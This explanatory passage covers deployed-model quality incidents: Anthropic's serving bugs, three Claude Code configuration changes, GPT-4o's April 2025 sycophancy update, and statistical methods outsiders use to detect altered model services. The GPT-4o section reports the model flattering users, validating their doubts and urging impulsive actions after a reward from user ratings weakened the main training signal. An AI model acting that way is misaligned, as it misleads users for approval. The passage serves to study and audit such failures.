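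Ordinary truncation removes unlikely tokens, but this fault could remove the most likely one. In the earlier example, "Paris" has probability 0.92 after "The capital of France is". If the fault removes it, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities from a total of 0.08 to 1, so a token that started at 0.02 now comes up about a quarter of the time. The weights favour "Paris" as strongly as before, but a tester who saw only the answers might conclude that the model no longer knew the capital.

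The bug was hard to catch because its appearance depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted by Willison). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing.

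Differences between platforms gave some clues, but with three faults active, they also made reports contradict one another. The two TPU faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The routing fault affected both, but at its peak it reached only 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025).

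Engineers then reversed the changes one by one. They rolled back the sampling code for Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, and did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. They could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4, so the evidence that the model was affected is weak. Anthropic later replaced the approximate search with an exact one and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision. It published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

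Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This addresses the accusation about motive, but Anthropic had used the approximate search to save computation and accepted a small loss of efficiency when it switched to the exact version. Even if users were wrong about the company's intentions, they could therefore have been right that a method meant to save computation had made the model worse. Kellogg welcomed the details but considered them minimal transparency and thought users were owed more. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the engineer Mike Hearn criticises an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and says Anthropic's remedies rely too heavily on evaluating the model's answers instead.

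### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similar episode in March and April 2026. This time the model's arithmetic was apparently sound, and the problems came from layers around it. The dates and symptoms are from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
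| Bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, on high, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic added notices telling users they could switch back, but most stayed on the default. It restored the high default after 34 days of complaints. These users evidently preferred better code even if it took longer, although longer reasoning doesn't improve every behaviour in controlled tests.

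The deletion bug came from a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn from then on, keeping only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost its reasoning from the current task as well.

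The agent could then keep working with little record of why it had started. The weights were the same, but the plan was no longer in the model's input, so the agent might have looked careless or unable to stick to a plan. The bug also made the system reprocess more text for each request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product failed to catch this bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code change along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

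The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, more concise without changing its weights. Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions that limited the model to 25 words between uses of tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. They used a wider range of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3 per cent drop caused by the brevity line.

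Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks the evaluation contained, so it is hard to judge how precise that figure is. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But an ablation measures a line's effect with the other instructions in place, and Anthropic attributes the damage to this line combined with other prompt changes. With different surrounding instructions, the same line might have caused a larger drop or none.

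The best evidence that the weights were not responsible is Anthropic's report that its API, which lets developers call the same models directly from their own software, was unaffected throughout. The API and the affected product used the same weights but behaved differently, so the cause had to be something that only one of them used.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that many users instead speculated that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Customers also complained of being "gaslit", because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the decline in Claude Code had specific technical causes. The two explanations overlap, since medium effort uses fewer tokens and the deletion bug began with a change meant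 to save resources. The published causes do not show how much a shortage of computing power influenced either decision.

The outside measurements in Nolan's article don't settle the matter. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47 per cent drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That is far larger than the 3 per cent figure, which concerns a single instruction on one evaluation. Another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52 per cent of tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51 per cent for the much older Opus 4.1. This compares models instead of dates, so it can't show a decline during March. After Anthropic published its explanation, one user complained that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, although the company said all three problems had ended on 20 April.

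### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to training.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

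An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on users' ratings. If training gives the main signal 60 per cent of the weight and the ratings 40 per cent, the candid answer's advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal has the larger weight.

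OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. So editing the prompt could suppress much of a behaviour that training had caused. If engineers had stopped after that edit, they might have wrongly concluded from its success that the old prompt was at fault.

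The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward did, because it reversed every change in the update at once. OpenAI would have to train another version without the reward to test its effect alone, and it reports no such experiment. It calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the trial was a poor safeguard against it because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

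OpenAI promised in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine both its training techniques and system prompts. Willison called that account "relatively thin" but praised the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

An observer could reasonably have said that the April GPT-4o seemed to have a new objective, winning the user's approval. The other incidents show little sign of one, since gibberish and stray Thai characters look like damage, and a forgetful or terse programming agent looks less capable, not differently motivated. None of these companies traced deceptive or strategic behaviour to a serving fault. The incidents are strong evidence that the run-time procedure can degrade or alter a model's work in commercial use, but they provide little evidence about whether it can change the goal a model seems to have.

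These cases are also a selected group, because users had to notice each change and the developer had to find a cause and publish it. A fault that made a model slightly more likely to bend a rule, without making its work worse, might draw no complaints.

### What an outsider can establish

Users often have little information during a problem. The first notice of OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, reported a possible issue with three of the company's API services but gave no symptoms or cause. Anyone outside the company who wanted to know more would have to study the model's outputs.

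*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to trace a deployed system's behaviour to hidden sampler settings. The researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, and its 115 answers included only 14 of the 20 numbers. A fair die rolled 115 times has about a 95 per cent chance of showing every face at least once, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. One possible explanation was that truncation had removed the other six numbers.

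The method compares prompts with different numbers of possible answers, such as a request for a random adverb and a sentence that needs a month. Top-k sampling allows the same number of tokens in both cases, while top-p usually allows many more adverbs than months. The method estimates k by counting the different words that appear. On four open models with k set between 1 and 500, the estimates were off by an average of 0.9 to 2.3.

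Estimating p is harder because it requires the probabilities from before truncation. If the die's 20 faces were equally likely, seeing 14 of them would mean p was between 0.65 and 0.70. Ippolito and colleagues instead took their probabilities from versions of GPT-3 and got 0.79 from the die prompt. Their four prompts gave values from 0.74 to 0.86, averaging 0.81. They could not check the result against OpenAI's real setting.

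Other mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Training may have taught the model to avoid some numbers. A service that stores and reuses answers would look like greedy decoding, and one that spreads requests over several models, each using greedy decoding, could look like top-k. An observer faces the same difficulty with preferences and temperature, although here a known open model can stand in for the hidden probabilities.

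The method suits today's reasoning models poorly because it assumes that the first visible word comes straight from a truncated distribution. A reasoning model may instead settle on a number in its hidden reasoning and then report it with near certainty. Outsiders also often can't test the effect of the sampler by varying it, because many recent closed models don't allow changes to their sampler settings. In Claude Code, the main control users have is the effort setting.

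A more general approach is to ask whether two services behave alike, without trying to work out their settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that compares a commercial service with the published weights of the model it is supposed to be running. The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the answers are, position by position:

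distance = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and "yes" makes up 50 per cent of the reference answers and 90 per cent of the service's. Two reference answers then match 50 per cent of the time, two service answers 82 per cent, and one of each 50 per cent. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same. To check whether chance could explain a distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

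In trials with deliberately altered models, the test typically caught the change 77.4 per cent of the time with about ten answers per prompt. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save computation). In a separate trial, the test also detected a small amount of extra training. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same weights.

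Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, requesting temperature 1 from each. Eleven differed from the published weights, far more than expected by chance at their 1 per cent significance level. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the outputs. Each test cost at most a dollar. Together.ai's services all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company but did not share the research with it before publication.

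Every Perplexity service failed Gao and colleagues' test of whether its answers matched those from the original weights. When they asked Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B to continue a passage about a book of interviews, all three printed answers gave the same publisher and year, while the original weights produced more variety. On the main test, the service's answers were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Perplexity might have altered the weights, or its sampler might have ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one. Either change would make the answers less varied, and the test can't distinguish between them.

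Published weights are useful but not essential, because a tester can also compare a closed service with its own earlier answers or with the official version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official versions with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave answers that differed detectably from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the result covers only the prompts tested. Llama services also failed more often on programming and general instructions than on continuing Wikipedia articles, so an auditor who used only the Wikipedia prompts would have missed some differences.

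Users can sometimes see how many tokens a model uses, which gives a more direct view of one run-time setting. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), by the developer micjm, compared OpenAI's models with rival agents on the same real tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used fairly normal amounts of reasoning, but both 6.2 versions used far less than their rivals. micjm concluded that OpenAI had tuned the new models to save money.

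The token counts support the claim that the models reason less, but OpenAI's motive is a guess. The counts also don't show whether OpenAI trained the new weights to reason more briefly or gave them a smaller reasoning budget at run time. Running the old and new versions at the same effort setting wouldn't necessarily settle this, because a company can change how much reasoning "high" stands for from one model to the next. Anthropic, for example, calibrates its effort levels for each model.
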